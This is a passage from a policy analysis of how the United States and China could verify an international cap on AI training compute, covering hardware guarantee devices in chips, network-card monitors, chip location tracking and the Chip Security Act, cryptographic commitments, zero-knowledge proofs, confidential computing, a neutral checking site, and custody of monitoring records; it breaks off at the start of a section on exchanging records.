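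For a cap on training compute, the two governments would thus do better to rely mainly on hardware checks and use interviews to follow up on discrepancies. No hardware can yet check rules about research, but the draft treaty shows how inspectors could enforce some of them without access to a whole company. Before a training run above 10²² FLOP, the developer has to submit its code and data. American and Chinese inspectors at the site then check that the run uses only approved methods. Staff of the treaty's technical body read the material under supervision, the system logs what they open, and inspectors may not remove any data or storage devices. Chinese inspectors would still see an American company's training code, but not its messages, failed experiments or plans for the next model.

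## Could the same device in every AI chip bind all states alike?

A device inside every AI chip could apply the same rule to American and Chinese chips, whoever owns them. But it would bind only chips that contain it, and the few states able to manufacture AI chips could later make some without it. The most detailed design is the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or flexHEG. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025) describe it in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, part of a three-part report for the British research agency ARIA.

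The argument for putting the same device in every AI chip starts from the lack of an inspector whom both governments would trust to look at everything and report only whether each side complied. A device could do that job if both governments could examine how it works. It would also run all the time in every data center, so a state would gain nothing from having more buildings than inspectors can visit.

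### How the device works

FlexHEG has two main parts. The guarantee processor is a small computer that sits between the AI chip and everything outside it, and can read the data and instructions going in and out. The secure enclosure is a sealed case around the chip and the processor. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) suggests a guarantee processor with about 1/192 of the computing power of Nvidia's Blackwell chip, which is enough to repeat a sample of the chip's work and check the results. Because the processor is simple, its designers could publish every detail of it without giving away Nvidia's or Huawei's secrets.

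Enforcing a compute threshold requires an accurate count of training FLOP. An operator might claim that 80% of a data center is answering customers' questions when every chip in it is training one model. To prevent this, each guarantee processor logs its chip's operations and attaches the log to everything the chip sends to other chips. The receiving chip's processor merges that log with its own, keeping a separate line for each chip.

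Suppose chip A performs 2,000 operations and sends the result to chip B, which performs 1,000 more and sends its result back. A log with a separate line for each chip gives the correct total of 3,000, whereas a single running total would count A's work twice and reach 5,000. For a cluster of a million chips, the log takes up only about 30 megabytes.

A developer could also stop a run just below the limit and feed the partly trained model into a new run, disguised as ordinary data. Petrie and Aarne therefore propose that auditors vouch for outside data or that operators wait before using it. With a limit of 10²⁶ FLOP and a wait of three months, splitting a run of 10²⁷ FLOP this way would require ten stages and take more than two years.

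The device reports its result in a signed statement called an attestation. Each device holds a secret key, and the manufacturer publishes a matching public key. If the inspecting state asks whether a model stayed below 10²⁵ FLOP, the processor signs the answer with the secret key, and the inspecting state uses the public key to check that the signature came from a genuine device. The answer doesn't have to include the exact count, the code or the training data.

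This works only if the list of public keys is accurate. If Nvidia alone kept the list, China would have to trust that nobody had added a key for a fake device. Petrie and Aarne suggest that each government monitoring production publish its own list, so that others can compare the lists.

The enclosure stops an operator from copying the secret key and signing false statements. A fine wire mesh in its walls can detect a cut or drill hole, and the device then erases its keys. It could also ruin the AI chip with a burst of voltage. Building the enclosure is hard, partly because the chip inside may give off 1,200 watts of heat, so air or liquid has to pass through the walls. Petrie and Aarne think states could probably break into the best existing enclosures, though nobody knows what that would cost per device.

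Governments can change the rules by updating the device's software. The processor accepts an update only if enough parties on a fixed list have signed it, say four governments out of five. To stop operators from ignoring updates, the device could block the chip unless it gets a new version every three months or so.

### Reporting a breach or preventing it

A flexHEG could report whether its owner has followed a rule, or it could stop the chip from breaking the rule. If it only reports, an operator can train whatever it likes or stop providing attestations, and other states have to decide how to respond. They might cut off a small country's chip supply but send the United States a diplomatic protest for the same breach. A device that halts every run at 10²⁵ FLOP would stop American and Indian runs at the same point, so the consequences would be closer to equal.

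Enforcement needs better hardware than reporting does. If the device only reports, tampering only needs to leave traces that inspectors can find later. To enforce a rule, the device must disable the chip before the operator can disable the device, even if the operator doesn't mind getting caught.

Enforcement also raises the fear that a rival could switch off a country's chips from abroad. Petrie and colleagues propose keeping the self-destruct circuit separate from the guarantee processor so that nobody could trigger it remotely. But a chip that needs an update every three months stops working if the update doesn't come. Anyone who can block updates can still disable the chips, only more slowly, so the rules on operating licenses and vetoes matter as much as the hardware.

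In either form, the device can assess only the computation, not its purpose. Searching a computer network for weaknesses takes the same operations whether the user wants to repair them or exploit them. The device is therefore much better suited to a cap on training compute than to a ban on misuse.

### Time and cost

Petrie and Aarne estimate that an outside team could develop a working version for between $10 million and $100 million. Even $100 million is only about the price of 3,000 H100 chips.

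| Task | Person-years |
|---|---|
| Enclosure that shows signs of tampering | 2–10 |
| Study of existing processors | 2–4 |
| Open design for a guarantee processor | 10–40 |
| Accurate record of what the chips compute | about 24 |
| Automatic checks of that record | 4 for simple rules, at least 10 more for complex ones |

Companies could start using the device within two to four years if it is easy to add to existing servers. If chip designers have to build it in, Petrie and Aarne allow one to four years for the new designs and another 2.7 to 3.9 years for the new chips to displace older ones in leading AI work, for a total of 3.7 to 7.9 years. They wanted large-scale use by 2027, in time for a wave of data center construction. A project that began at the end of 2026 would be ready between late 2028 and late 2030 if companies could add the device to existing servers, and between 2030 and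 2034 if chip designers had to build it in.

The device would also make each chip more expensive. Petrie and Aarne guess that companies would accept a price increase of 1–2% in normal conditions and 5% if regulations required the device. For an H100 at its 2025 price, 5% is about $1,500. The average Chinese chip has about half the computing power of the average chip elsewhere, so if the device costs the same for every chip, China would pay about twice as much as the United States per unit of computing power.

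### Who would trust it

Neither government would want a sealed computer next to its best chips if its rival might have tampered with the design. Aarne and Petrie consider three ways to create trust: vetting an existing design, designing the device jointly, or having each bloc supply a redundant part.

Vetting security processors already on the market looks quickest, but companies usually develop them in a hurry, for customers who face much weaker attackers than a foreign intelligence service. Open-source designs such as OpenTitan are more promising because anyone can inspect them, though reviewers may still miss a deliberate weakness. Critics have long suspected the US National Security Agency of planting weaknesses in two American encryption standards.

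In a joint project, engineers from each side would have to justify every design choice to the other. This would make it much harder to introduce a hidden weakness, because an odd choice without a good reason would stand out. Joint design matters most for the enclosure, because mathematicians can prove some properties of software and chip logic, but there is no comparable way to prove that an enclosure is secure.

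If the two sides can't work together that closely, each bloc could supply its own guarantee processor. Every output would have to pass through both processors, and the device would lock if their results differed. Each bloc could also make its own enclosure, with one inside the other. Countries outside the blocs could trust the result as long as the two blocs didn't collude. In Aarne and Petrie's example, the extra parts raise the cost of the device from 5% to 10% of the chip's cost.

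Having two processors makes it harder to falsify reports, but if the device locks whenever they disagree, a saboteur could stop the chip with a hidden command in either one. Petrie and Aarne suggest using three processors that decide by majority, but the United States and China would then have to agree on who makes the third.

Aarne and Petrie also suggest that each bloc could build the enclosures for the other's chips, which would give each good reason to make them strong. They reject this swap for the guarantee processor, because its maker could hide a way to restrict the other side's chips. Their use of different approaches for the two parts seems sensible, because reviewers can check an existing open design for the processor, while the enclosure probably needs a joint project.

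### Watching the factories

A factory could secretly make something other than the trusted design. Aarne and Petrie would therefore have each major bloc keep at least one person in the factory at all times, along with cameras. An international body would control the equipment so that nobody could switch it to another design without permission. Someone other than the manufacturer would test every guarantee processor. The finished devices would travel in sealed packaging and go to customers at random, so that a cheat could not send a compromised batch to a particular buyer.

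Inspectors would also take a small random sample of finished devices, perhaps one in 1,000, and examine them in great detail. They would try to set off the self-destruct mechanism and compare images of the chip with the approved design. If the sampling rate is p and a cheat has compromised n devices, the chance that the sample includes at least one of them is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

A footnote in the report describes this formula as the chance that the sample includes no compromised devices. The table shows what the compromised devices could do at the speed of an H100, and how often sampling at each of two rates would catch them.

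| Compromised devices | Possible use | Caught at 1 in 1,000 | Caught at 1 in 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Could be enough to steal a model | 0.1% | 1% |
| 100 | 10²⁴ FLOP in about 290 days | 9.5% | 63% |
| 1,000 | 10²⁴ FLOP in about a month | 63% | over 99.9% |
| 3,000 | 10²⁵ FLOP in about 100 days | 95% | over 99.9% |

Testing one device in 1,000 would therefore work well for a threshold of 10²⁵ but poorly for the MIRI draft treaty's ban at 10²⁴, and it would do almost nothing against the theft of a model. Testing one in 100 would work much better, but it would mean testing 100,000 of every ten million chips. If the tests ruined those chips, the loss would be about $3 billion at the H100's price. The percentages hold only if inspectors always recognize a compromised device. If they missed half of the compromised devices they examined, the chance of catching at least one of 1,000 would fall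 from 63% to 39%.

Sampling devices at a fixed rate treats large and small states equally, unlike a fixed quota of site visits. The odds of catching a state that cheats depend on how many devices it has compromised, not on how many chips it has in total.

Operators could also tamper with devices after delivery, so inspectors would need a register of owners and the right to check devices at random. Aarne and Petrie propose that each device record when it is on or off. An operator who switched off 500 chips for a week would then have to explain why.

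### Chips without the device

Millions of AI chips already exist without a guarantee processor. Aarne and Petrie propose counting them and recalling some to add the device, while inspectors monitor the rest. They would probably exempt gaming chips, since large companies hardly use them for AI and inspectors would notice if they started to.

If the world's AI computing power keeps doubling every nine months, the chips that exist on the starting date will make up only about 6% of the total after three years. But any that still work could do as much forbidden training as before. The United States owns most of them, so a rule for new chips alone would leave it with far more uncovered computing power than China.

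China's separate chip supply is a bigger obstacle. Huawei designs leading Chinese AI chips, and the Chinese manufacturer SMIC makes them. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that Nvidia has stopped selling even the H200 to China. An American law requiring a device in every Nvidia chip would therefore reach few of the new chips China buys legally. Covering China would mean putting the device in Huawei's chips as well.

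Separate supply also weakens oversight of production. Sending devices to customers at random protects the United States if both countries buy from the same factories, but if SMIC sells only to Chinese customers, every compromised device it makes will end up in China anyway. American inspectors would want to spend time inside SMIC, where they could learn how many good chips it produces and which foreign machines it depends on. That information would help Washington design export controls. Chinese inspectors would want access to TSMC in Taiwan, which Beijing claims as its own territory, so even the paperwork for a visit would cause a dispute.

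Petrie and colleagues suggest producing the key security parts separately. If the guarantee processor came from its own plant, inspectors could watch that plant closely and learn less about how each country makes its best AI chips. They would still have to check that every AI chip received a guarantee processor.

### States that can make their own chips

Petrie and colleagues acknowledge that a state with its own chip production could gradually leave the agreement by making chips without the device. The United States and China could do this, but India and Malaysia could not make competitive AI chips on their own. The same device would therefore bind importers more tightly than producers, even if every chip enforced the same rule.

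Control of chipmaking equipment could narrow this gap. Chipmakers depend on lithography machines from the Dutch company ASML and on other tools from the Japanese company Tokyo Electron. The Dutch and Japanese governments could require every buyer to admit inspectors. Aarne and Petrie propose registering some of this equipment and checking at random that it is still on the declared production line. This would work well for new factories but less well for existing Chinese ones, which already have their machines.

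The United States is using the same control for a different purpose. The Match Act, a bill before Congress in December 2026, would restrict sales of chipmaking tools to China. Eastland reports that American officials would negotiate with allies and then impose the controls beyond US borders. Companies such as ASML would also need American permission to service restricted machines in China. If the bill works, China will find it harder to make chips outside an agreement, while the United States and its allies could still do so. China would then have good reason to think that a common device binds the United States less strictly than China.

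### Putting the device outside the chip

Off-chip devices could be ready sooner and would work with existing chips. Petrie and Aarne compare several places to put the guarantee functions, including hardware already in the server.

| Location | Time to readiness | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Software that uses security keys already in the hardware | Near term | Can't stop a forbidden run, and a skilled attacker with physical access could fake the record |
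| New firmware (built-in control software) on existing processors | 2–4 years if easy to integrate | Needs the manufacturer's help and is hard for outsiders to audit |
| Plug-in management card | 2–4 years if easy to integrate | Sits off the main data path, so false readings are easier |
| Network card | 2–4 years if easy to integrate | Doesn't carry the direct traffic between chips in a server |
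| Built into the AI chip | 3.7–7.9 years | Impossible to add to existing chips |

The network card is their preferred starting point. A large training run has to send data between servers, and the card handles that traffic. It can also read the chip's memory, though a skilled attacker might fake those readings. Encrypting all the data an H100 sends to the wider network takes computing equal to about 0.5% of the chip's capacity, compared with 11% for encrypting all the traffic to and from its memory. Amazon already uses its own network cards in Nvidia servers, so a replacement card doesn't have to come from the chip's designer.

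A network card would also bind states more equally. The same design could work with Nvidia's and Huawei's chips, and operators could install it in older servers, which would reduce the American advantage in uncovered chips. But an operator could bypass it by running an extra cable between servers. Seals, cameras and occasional visits would make this risky, because a long training run needs many of these cables for weeks or months. For an agreement in the next few years, a network card that only reports, with inspectors to check the cables, is more realistic than a self-destructing chip.

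### How China has received one-sided versions

Petrie and colleagues expect the technology to develop partly through US export controls. The United States might first require security devices in data centers abroad, and other governments could adopt them later under international oversight. China's treatment of Nvidia in 2025 gives reason to doubt this plan.

The H20 is a weaker chip that Nvidia designed for China to comply with American export rules. On 31 July 2025, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged backdoors in the H20, meaning hidden ways to access or control it. The regulator cited calls in the US Congress for tracking features in exported chips, and claims that Nvidia had the technology to locate chips and shut them down remotely. Nvidia denied that its chips contained backdoors or kill switches. The regulator published no technical evidence, and it may have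 wanted to steer buyers toward Chinese chips. But American proposals to track chips had given the regulator a plausible reason to distrust the H20.

The proposal was the Chip Security Act, which members of both parties had introduced that May to stop smuggling. One way to check a chip's location is to time its replies, as Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* explains. A trusted server sends a signal, and the chip returns an answer signed with its key. Signals in optical fiber travel about 200 kilometers per millisecond, so if a server in Singapore gets the reply within 5 milliseconds, the round trip is at most 1,000 kilometers and the chip is at most 500 kilometers away. It could be in Malaysia but not in Shenzhen, which is about 2,600 kilometers away. An operator can delay a reply but can't make it arrive sooner, unless someone has copied the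 key to another machine.

The bill does not require this method. In March 2026 the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill 42 to 0, in a version that did not force companies to build in location tracking or remote shut-off, according to ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* (2026). The text, quoted in Rehman's *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026), would allow periodic audits at the customer's site instead. Rehman objects that smugglers could move the chips before audits held at predictable times. The Commerce Department would have up to a year to impose the requirement.

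That same month the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster, a Democratic sponsor of the bill, said Nvidia's representatives had told him privately that tracking was feasible, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). They never put this in writing. Nvidia has since said it will require some cloud companies outside the United States to use its software, which can track chips' locations for American audits.

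By early December 2026, congressional leaders had cleared the Chip Security Act and two other bills on chip exports to China for inclusion in the final annual defense bill, but Congress still had to pass the package. The version of the act Eastland describes would require advanced chips sent abroad to have a way to track their location or monitor the inventory. A month earlier, the Trump administration had discussed the three bills with lawmakers without endorsing them, The Korea Times reported in *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026).

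China has repeatedly objected to such measures. In July it denounced the plan to add the three bills to the defense package (Chow, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*, 2026). After the November restrictions on chips that Chinese companies rent abroad, a foreign ministry spokesman accused Washington of "long-arm jurisdiction" (Xinhua, *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"*, 2026). These objections are mainly to losing access to chips, so they don't show that Beijing would reject a tracking device if American chips carried it too and China could verify the results.

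The Chip Security Act covers chips that go abroad but not those that stay in the United States. A reciprocal version would let Chinese servers check the location of chips in Tennessee, just as American servers would check chips in Malaysia.

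## Can cryptography and confidential computing remove the secrecy objection?

Cryptography could let inspectors check what a data center has computed without showing them the code, the data or the model, the secrets a leading state most fears exposing. By December 2026 researchers had working versions of the main tools, but nobody had combined them into a system that the United States and China could both trust. Such a system would still reveal some facts, including the number and type of chips, and China may have more reason than the United States to hide those.

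The ideal is a check that reveals only whether a state kept the rule. Harack and colleagues call it verifiable confidential computing. Nobody else could tell what the inspected state had computed, but that state could later prove exactly and completely what it had done. Completeness is the hard part, because a company might prove that its declared model wrote a certain reply while other chips in the same building trained a forbidden model. To verify a cap on training, the company must also show that its chips did nothing else. No existing system fully meets this ideal, but four tools each supply part of it.

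### Commitments

A cryptographic commitment is a short string that fixes data without revealing it. People usually make one with a hash function, which turns a file of any size into a string of, say, 64 characters. Changing one letter of the file changes the whole string, and nobody knows a practical way to find a different file with the same string.

Suppose an American laboratory hashes its training code in January and gives the resulting string to Chinese inspectors, who can't recover the code from it. When a dispute arises in June, the laboratory discloses the code inside a secure facility, and a computer there hashes it again. If the strings match, the code is the same as in January.

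Hashing alone does not hide data that an inspector could guess. If the laboratory committed only to the number of chips in a training run, an inspector could hash every number up to a million and look for the match. The laboratory would therefore add a long random number to the data before hashing it.

Commitments take very little time to compute. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) reports committing to all the intermediate values from one use of Llama-2-7B, a small open model, in 5.8 milliseconds. An inspector can then ask to see a few of those values and check them in about 12 milliseconds. An older system, zkLLM, took 388 seconds to produce a full cryptographic proof for the same model. The quick check sacrifices some certainty because it relies on assumptions about how models' internal values differ.

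A cryptographic commitment doesn't show that the data is true, since an operator could hash a false log. The hash is therefore most useful when it comes from hardware that the data must pass through and that the inspecting state trusts.

### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Suppose Ann has a red ball and a green ball that look identical to Bo, who is color-blind, and she wants to prove that their colors differ. Bo puts the balls behind his back, swaps them or leaves them as they were, and shows them again. Ann says whether he swapped them, and they repeat this 20 times. If the balls were the same color, she would have to guess, and she would get all 20 right only about once in a million attempts. Bo ends up convinced, but he still doesn't know which ball is red.

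For an AI agreement, the statement to be proved might be that the committed code and data produced the committed model in fewer than 10²⁵ FLOP. The main difficulty has been the amount of computation such proofs require. In 2025 Harack and colleagues considered them impractical at scale, and in February 2026 *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* still described them as infeasible for large models.

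Those judgments are already out of date for inference (running a finished model). In *Sable*, Solberg (2026) proved a 4,096-token computation by Qwen2.5-32B, a Chinese open model with 32 billion parameters, in 92.5 seconds on a single chip, at a cost of about 6.4 cents. Proving takes 41 to 50 times as long as the computation, and each proof for a text of that length is about 140 megabytes.

However, Sable's proofs are not zero-knowledge. About 19,000 of them would reveal the weights of a secret model, so Sable suits only models that are already public. Solberg also describes FlashProve, a system from the American AI company Anthropic that does hide the weights. It works on a model with 400 billion parameters, about 16 billion of them active for any one token, and processes about 111 tokens per second on one H100. By default, each proof covers 1,024 tokens and checks only the next token. FlashProve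 also can't detect when an operator cuts a reply short.

Both systems need a version of the model that uses only whole numbers. A proof needs one exact result, but ordinary AI chips can give slightly different results for the same question because the order in which they round decimals can vary between runs. In Sable, converting the model changes its most likely next token in about 14% of cases. A company that wanted to prove its replies this way would have to serve the converted model to its customers.

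Training is much harder to prove, and the published results are small in scale. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) covers models with up to 13 billion parameters and checks 512 tokens at a time. Each check takes about 131 seconds for the largest model. At that rate, one machine would need more than 120,000 years to prove every part of a run with 15 trillion tokens. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) proves fine-tuning, a short further round of training, at 17 to 31 seconds per step. A job of 10,000 steps would take two to four days to prove.

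Inspectors could instead ask for proofs of a random sample of the work. A training run of 10²⁵ FLOP takes 2,900 H100s for 100 days. If proving it took 41 to 50 times as much compute as the run, as proving inference does in Sable, a full proof would take 119,000 to 145,000 H100s for another 100 days. Proving a random 0.1% of the work would add only 4–5% to the compute used for the run.

### Confidential computing

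Confidential computing processes data inside protected hardware, so that others learn the result but not the data. Suppose China has 1,000 secret questions that test whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon, and an American company has a secret model. Both sides encrypt their data and send it to the same chip. The chip shows by attestation that it is running the agreed program. It then decrypts the data internally, puts the questions to the model, and outputs only "pass" or "fail".

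Both the model and the test questions need protection. A company that knew the questions in advance could train its model to pass that particular test, and a good test of biological weapons knowledge contains some of that knowledge.

Nvidia's H100 and later chips support confidential computing. The chip does the ordinary computation instead of constructing a proof, which avoids the 41-fold overhead. But large models run on many chips, and in 2025 most AI hardware couldn't encrypt the fastest links between them. Harack and colleagues expected Nvidia's newer products to change that.

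The greater doubt is security. Harack (2026), the Oxford report's lead author, judges in *AI Verification* that the technology is probably good enough for commercial models. But its designers did not build it to stop great powers, and if the United States or China made a serious effort to break it, "it might be foolhardy to bet against them". Scher and Thiergart also doubt that existing chips could withstand a well-resourced state. Researchers with physical access have already broken commercial protected hardware, and a government has that access to every chip on its territory.

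### Re-running random samples

An operator can also divide its declared work into small pieces and commit to the inputs and outputs of each one. Inspectors pick pieces at random, and a computer they trust reruns them to check whether the outputs match. The formula for sampling flexHEG devices applies here too, with p as the share of pieces that are false and n as the number of checks.

Suppose an operator declares a million pieces and falsifies 1,000 (0.1%). *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) reports that 3,200 checks would expose this 96% of the time. The same number of checks would work just as well for a billion pieces if the same share were false.

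Ruling out a single forbidden run still takes more checks in a larger state, because the run makes up a smaller share of that state's work. The table's assumptions are that a state hides a 10²⁵ FLOP run among 100 days of declared work on H100s, and that each piece of work represents the same amount of chip time.

| Chips covered | Hidden run's share of the work | Checks for a 95% chance of finding it |
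|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | 15% | 20 |
| 200,000 | 1.5% | 200 |
| 1.4 million (China in the earlier example) | 0.2% | 1,400 |
| 10 million (United States in the earlier example) | 0.03% | 10,300 |

The United States would thus face about seven times as many checks as China, but it could easily handle them. If each piece of work took one chip one minute, a single chip could repeat all 10,300 pieces in about a week. Compute accounting would require inspectors to verify 99.97% of the same work.

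*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) proposes devices on the network that log random samples of the data entering and leaving each AI chip. Inspectors would then rerun individual kernels, the short programs that a chip runs one after another, instead of a whole stretch of training.

Rounding is a problem here too, because an honest operator's results may differ slightly from the inspectors'. The check has to tolerate small differences, and a dishonest operator could hide data in them. Whole-number arithmetic like Sable's would remove these differences, with some loss of accuracy. The inspectors also need a computer that can repeat the work without leaking it and that both governments trust. Scher and Thiergart call this "a tall order".

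### The Oxford design

Harack and colleagues propose a way to supply that computer and connect it to the other tools. Suppose the United States and China have capped training runs at 10²⁵ FLOP, and an American company trains a model with 70 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens, which takes 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The check could go as follows.

1. American and Chinese engineers inspect the company's data center together. They set up a digital perimeter, a monitored boundary that data can't cross without leaving a trace, and both governments keep watching the hardware.
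2. While the model trains, hardware in the data center produces commitments to the code, the inputs and the results. China gets the strings and the company keeps the data.
3. The company later sends the data, in encrypted form, to a neutral data center that both governments have helped to build and inspect.
4. Computers at the neutral site hash the data and compare the results with China's strings. If they match, the computers run a program that both sides have approved. It could repeat random parts of the training and add up the FLOP.
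5. Both governments learn that the run stayed below the cap, and the neutral site deletes the data.

China would not find out that the model has 70 billion parameters, what text the company used or how its training method works.

In one variant, the company's own AI chips produce the commitments through confidential computing. This variant could start soonest because many data centers already have suitable chips, but China would have to trust Nvidia's hardware. In the other, network equipment produces the commitments by hashing the data that passes between machines. Like the network card described earlier, this variant works with older chips and with chips that one side distrusts.

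The network equipment still needs development. The chips in one training cluster exchange so much data that hashing all of it may be impractical, so Harack and colleagues suggest hashing only what enters and leaves each group of chips. They think engineers might design and install such devices within months if governments made it a priority, but they acknowledge that the cost and difficulty at scale are unknown. A state could use both variants at once, so that a cheat would have to defeat two unrelated systems.

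Even with network equipment, the neutral site needs protected chips. It has to process both sides' secrets on the same machines, so it depends on confidential computing in either variant. But the two governments would have to protect and monitor only that one site to the highest standard, which is easier than protecting every data center in two countries.

The approved program can apply only rules that software can check. It also works poorly for AI systems that use the internet during a task, because the inspectors can't reproduce what a website sent back, and the website could be used to move data out. An unclear answer could go to a human assessor inside the facility, who might signal the verdict with a flag visible from far outside the building.

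### Where the neutral site would stand

If the site were in the United States, China would worry that American agents might steal its data or tamper with the verdict, and the United States would have the same worries about a site in China. Treaty status like an embassy's would not remove these worries, since the host government could still seize the building by force.

Harack and colleagues therefore favor putting the building in a country not closely aligned with either side. The two governments would control the building jointly, so nothing could go in or out unless both agreed. Each might also keep the right to wipe or destroy every memory device there without asking the other. That would protect its secrets in an attack, but it would also let a government that expected a bad verdict destroy the evidence. The commitments would survive, however, and the treaty could require the inspected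 state to submit the data again.

The host of such a site would gain little power if the site only ran checks, but it could threaten to shut the site down. Having several sites in different countries would weaken that threat and allow a second opinion on an important case. It would also suit states such as India and Malaysia better than a single site that Washington and Beijing chose without them.

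One country could still have influence over the computers at a neutral site. The site would probably use Nvidia chips, because Nvidia makes most of the leading ones, and American export law could then affect which chips it received and who could use them. China might insist on Huawei chips as well.

The neutral site would also hold a new copy of the data that each state most wants to protect, so a spy could steal a model's weights there without breaking into the company. Harack and colleagues know of no public solution to the site's security problems, and mutual monitoring makes them worse because every camera feed is another way for data to leave. The two sides could cut the site off from all outside networks, but they would then have trouble monitoring it from home.

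The checking computers could instead sit inside the inspected state's own data center, behind equipment that lets only the verdict out. The weights would then never leave the country. The inspecting state would have to protect its computers and secret tests in its rival's territory, which is easier if the test only counts FLOP and contains no secrets. For a cap on training compute, the leading states may accept this arrangement more readily than sending their models abroad.

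### What researchers have built so far

The most complete demonstration involved Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute (a government body that tests AI models) and OpenMined (a nonprofit that develops tools for working with private data). Harack reports that they inspected each other's code and then ran it on private data from more than one organization, with each side's data hidden from the other. He thinks companies and government testers could use the method at scale now.

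The demonstration shows that the basic exchange works with today's technology. It doesn't show how well the exchange would resist an attack, because the participants were cooperating and none was a rival state trying to steal the data. It also tested a computation that the participants had chosen, while a treaty would require evidence about everything else the data center had done.

Naci Cankaya, an AI verification researcher, has concentrated on that second problem. Cankaya and colleagues designed a gateway that would sit between a data center and the outside world, hash all traffic in both directions, and send only the hashes to the inspecting state. An optical splitter, a piece of glass that divides a beam of light, would give the inspected state a copy of the signal sent to the inspecting state. The inspected state could then recompute every hash and confirm that the gateway sent nothing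 else.

The gateway is meant to keep the results of a secret training run inside the building. The operator could still try to hide data in ordinary traffic. An operator that could hide ten bytes in each of 100 million daily replies could smuggle out a gigabyte a day, and a one-terabyte model in less than three years. The gateway would therefore rewrite the parts of each message that could carry hidden data, such as port numbers, and even out the timing of messages.

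Some of the rewritten values must be random, because predictable ones would help hackers. The two governments would generate them with a coin-flip protocol. In the usual form, each side commits to a secret number, then both reveal their numbers and the device combines them. Neither side can steer the result, because each must choose before it sees the other's number.

This design's main advantage over a common chip is that it needs no processor that both governments trust. But it works only if guards and cameras ensure that all traffic goes through the gateway, and it assumes a data center that mainly answers customers' text requests. It also relies on a separate secure facility to re-run disputed work. Cankaya and colleagues have published only a specification, but they estimate that a small team could build a demonstration device in a few months.

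*All hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector*, by Cankaya, describes a meeting in Berkeley where around 40 specialists planned the next steps. They mostly agreed on a first system. The inspected state would declare its work, and the inspecting state would check it using devices added to existing data centers and a separate cluster that lets very little data out. The specialists were still planning small demonstrations, and moving secret data safely into the checking cluster remained a major problem.

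Cankaya also reports that mainland China has essentially no community working on AI verification for treaties. This gap could delay an agreement as much as any technical problem. Chinese experts would have to examine a Western design from the beginning before Beijing relied on it, and they might reasonably want to design parts of it themselves.

### What inspectors would still see

If all this worked, it would remove most of the American objection to a cap on training compute, because Chinese inspectors would never read the code, work logs or model files. A simple program could apply the cap by counting FLOP.

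Inspectors would still learn a good deal about the hardware. The commitments mean little unless both governments know where the data centers are and inspect them. Inspectors would see how many chips each site has, what type they are and how much power they use. They would also need more physical access than counting chips requires, because they would have to watch constantly for tampering.

Cryptography protects software secrets much better than hardware secrets. Like inspections that stop at the racks, it leaves visible mostly what China may want to hide, such as smuggled chips, so identical rules could expose China more than the United States. China could reduce this risk by asking the United States to promise not to use inspection data to enforce export controls, though it would be hard to verify that American officials kept the promise.

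The timing of the strings can also reveal information. If a device sent one string for every reply, China could count an American company's customer requests hour by hour, and a sudden change in the pattern might show when a new training run began. Sending strings at fixed intervals, with dummy strings when nothing had happened, would hide most of this.

Even the verdict leaks information if inspectors can choose the question. Suppose they know that a run took between 10²⁴ and 10²⁵ FLOP and may ask whether it exceeded any figure they name. Ten questions, each halving the range, would give them the true number to within 1%. The treaty should therefore fix the questions in advance and limit how often each side can ask them.

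### What both sides would still have to trust

With confidential computing, each side has to trust that the other's chip maker has not given its government a key for imitating a genuine chip. The neutral site could run each check on both Nvidia and Huawei chips and accept a verdict only if the results matched. If the program used whole-number arithmetic, correct chips of either make should give exactly the same result, so a mismatch would point to a fault or fraud.

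The two governments also have to trust the program. Both can read it before it runs, but parts of the inspecting state's tests may have to stay secret, and the inspected state must then make sure the hidden part sends out only a verdict. This is manageable for a program that counts FLOP but much harder for one that checks for dangerous abilities. The science of testing models is still at an early stage, as Scher and Thiergart point out, so even a perfectly private test could still give the wrong verdict.

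Finally, the check covers only the chips that a state has declared. To limit spare capacity on those chips, *Verifying International Agreements on AI* suggests filling most of a cluster's memory with known data, such as random numbers, and having inspectors confirm that the data is there. If 75 of an H100's 80 gigabytes hold random numbers, the chip has little room for a secret job at that moment.

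Undeclared chips produce no commitments. In the earlier example, the 28,000 chips that China did not declare could complete a run of 10²⁵ FLOP in about ten days, and every check at the neutral site would still pass.

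## Who should hold the monitoring data, and who should hold the keys?

Whoever stores the records from inspections, cameras and network devices could read, withhold or alter them. The United States and China could probably exchange basic lists of chips. More revealing records could stay encrypted in the country they come from, with the decryption key split among several holders. But any rule for using the key must either let others open a state's records without its consent or let that state block an investigation.

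### What a regime would store

The main record would be a register of chips. Under MIRI's draft treaty, each state would submit one within 120 days and update it every 90 days. For every cluster above the size limit, the register would give the location, the number and type of chips, their serial numbers and how they are connected. Aarne and Petrie would add chip factories and some of their equipment.

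The regime would also produce inspection reports, usage logs and camera recordings. For a sense of scale, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) collects data from more than 1,400 cameras and 400 radiation and other sensors, and has over 23,000 seals in place, according to an agency text that Scher and colleagues quote.

These records differ greatly in size. At 200 bytes per chip, a register of ten million chips takes up two gigabytes, so a thief could carry it out on a memory stick. Usage logs can be far larger. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that when a chatbot streams a reply, each token is sent in about 200 bytes of packaging. A company that sent customers a trillion tokens a day would need 73 petabytes of storage a year, before compression, to keep a full copy of that traffic.

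If the inspecting state holds a hash of each record, it can detect any later change. The choice of custodian therefore mainly affects who can read or withhold the data.

### Keeping records at home or exchanging them

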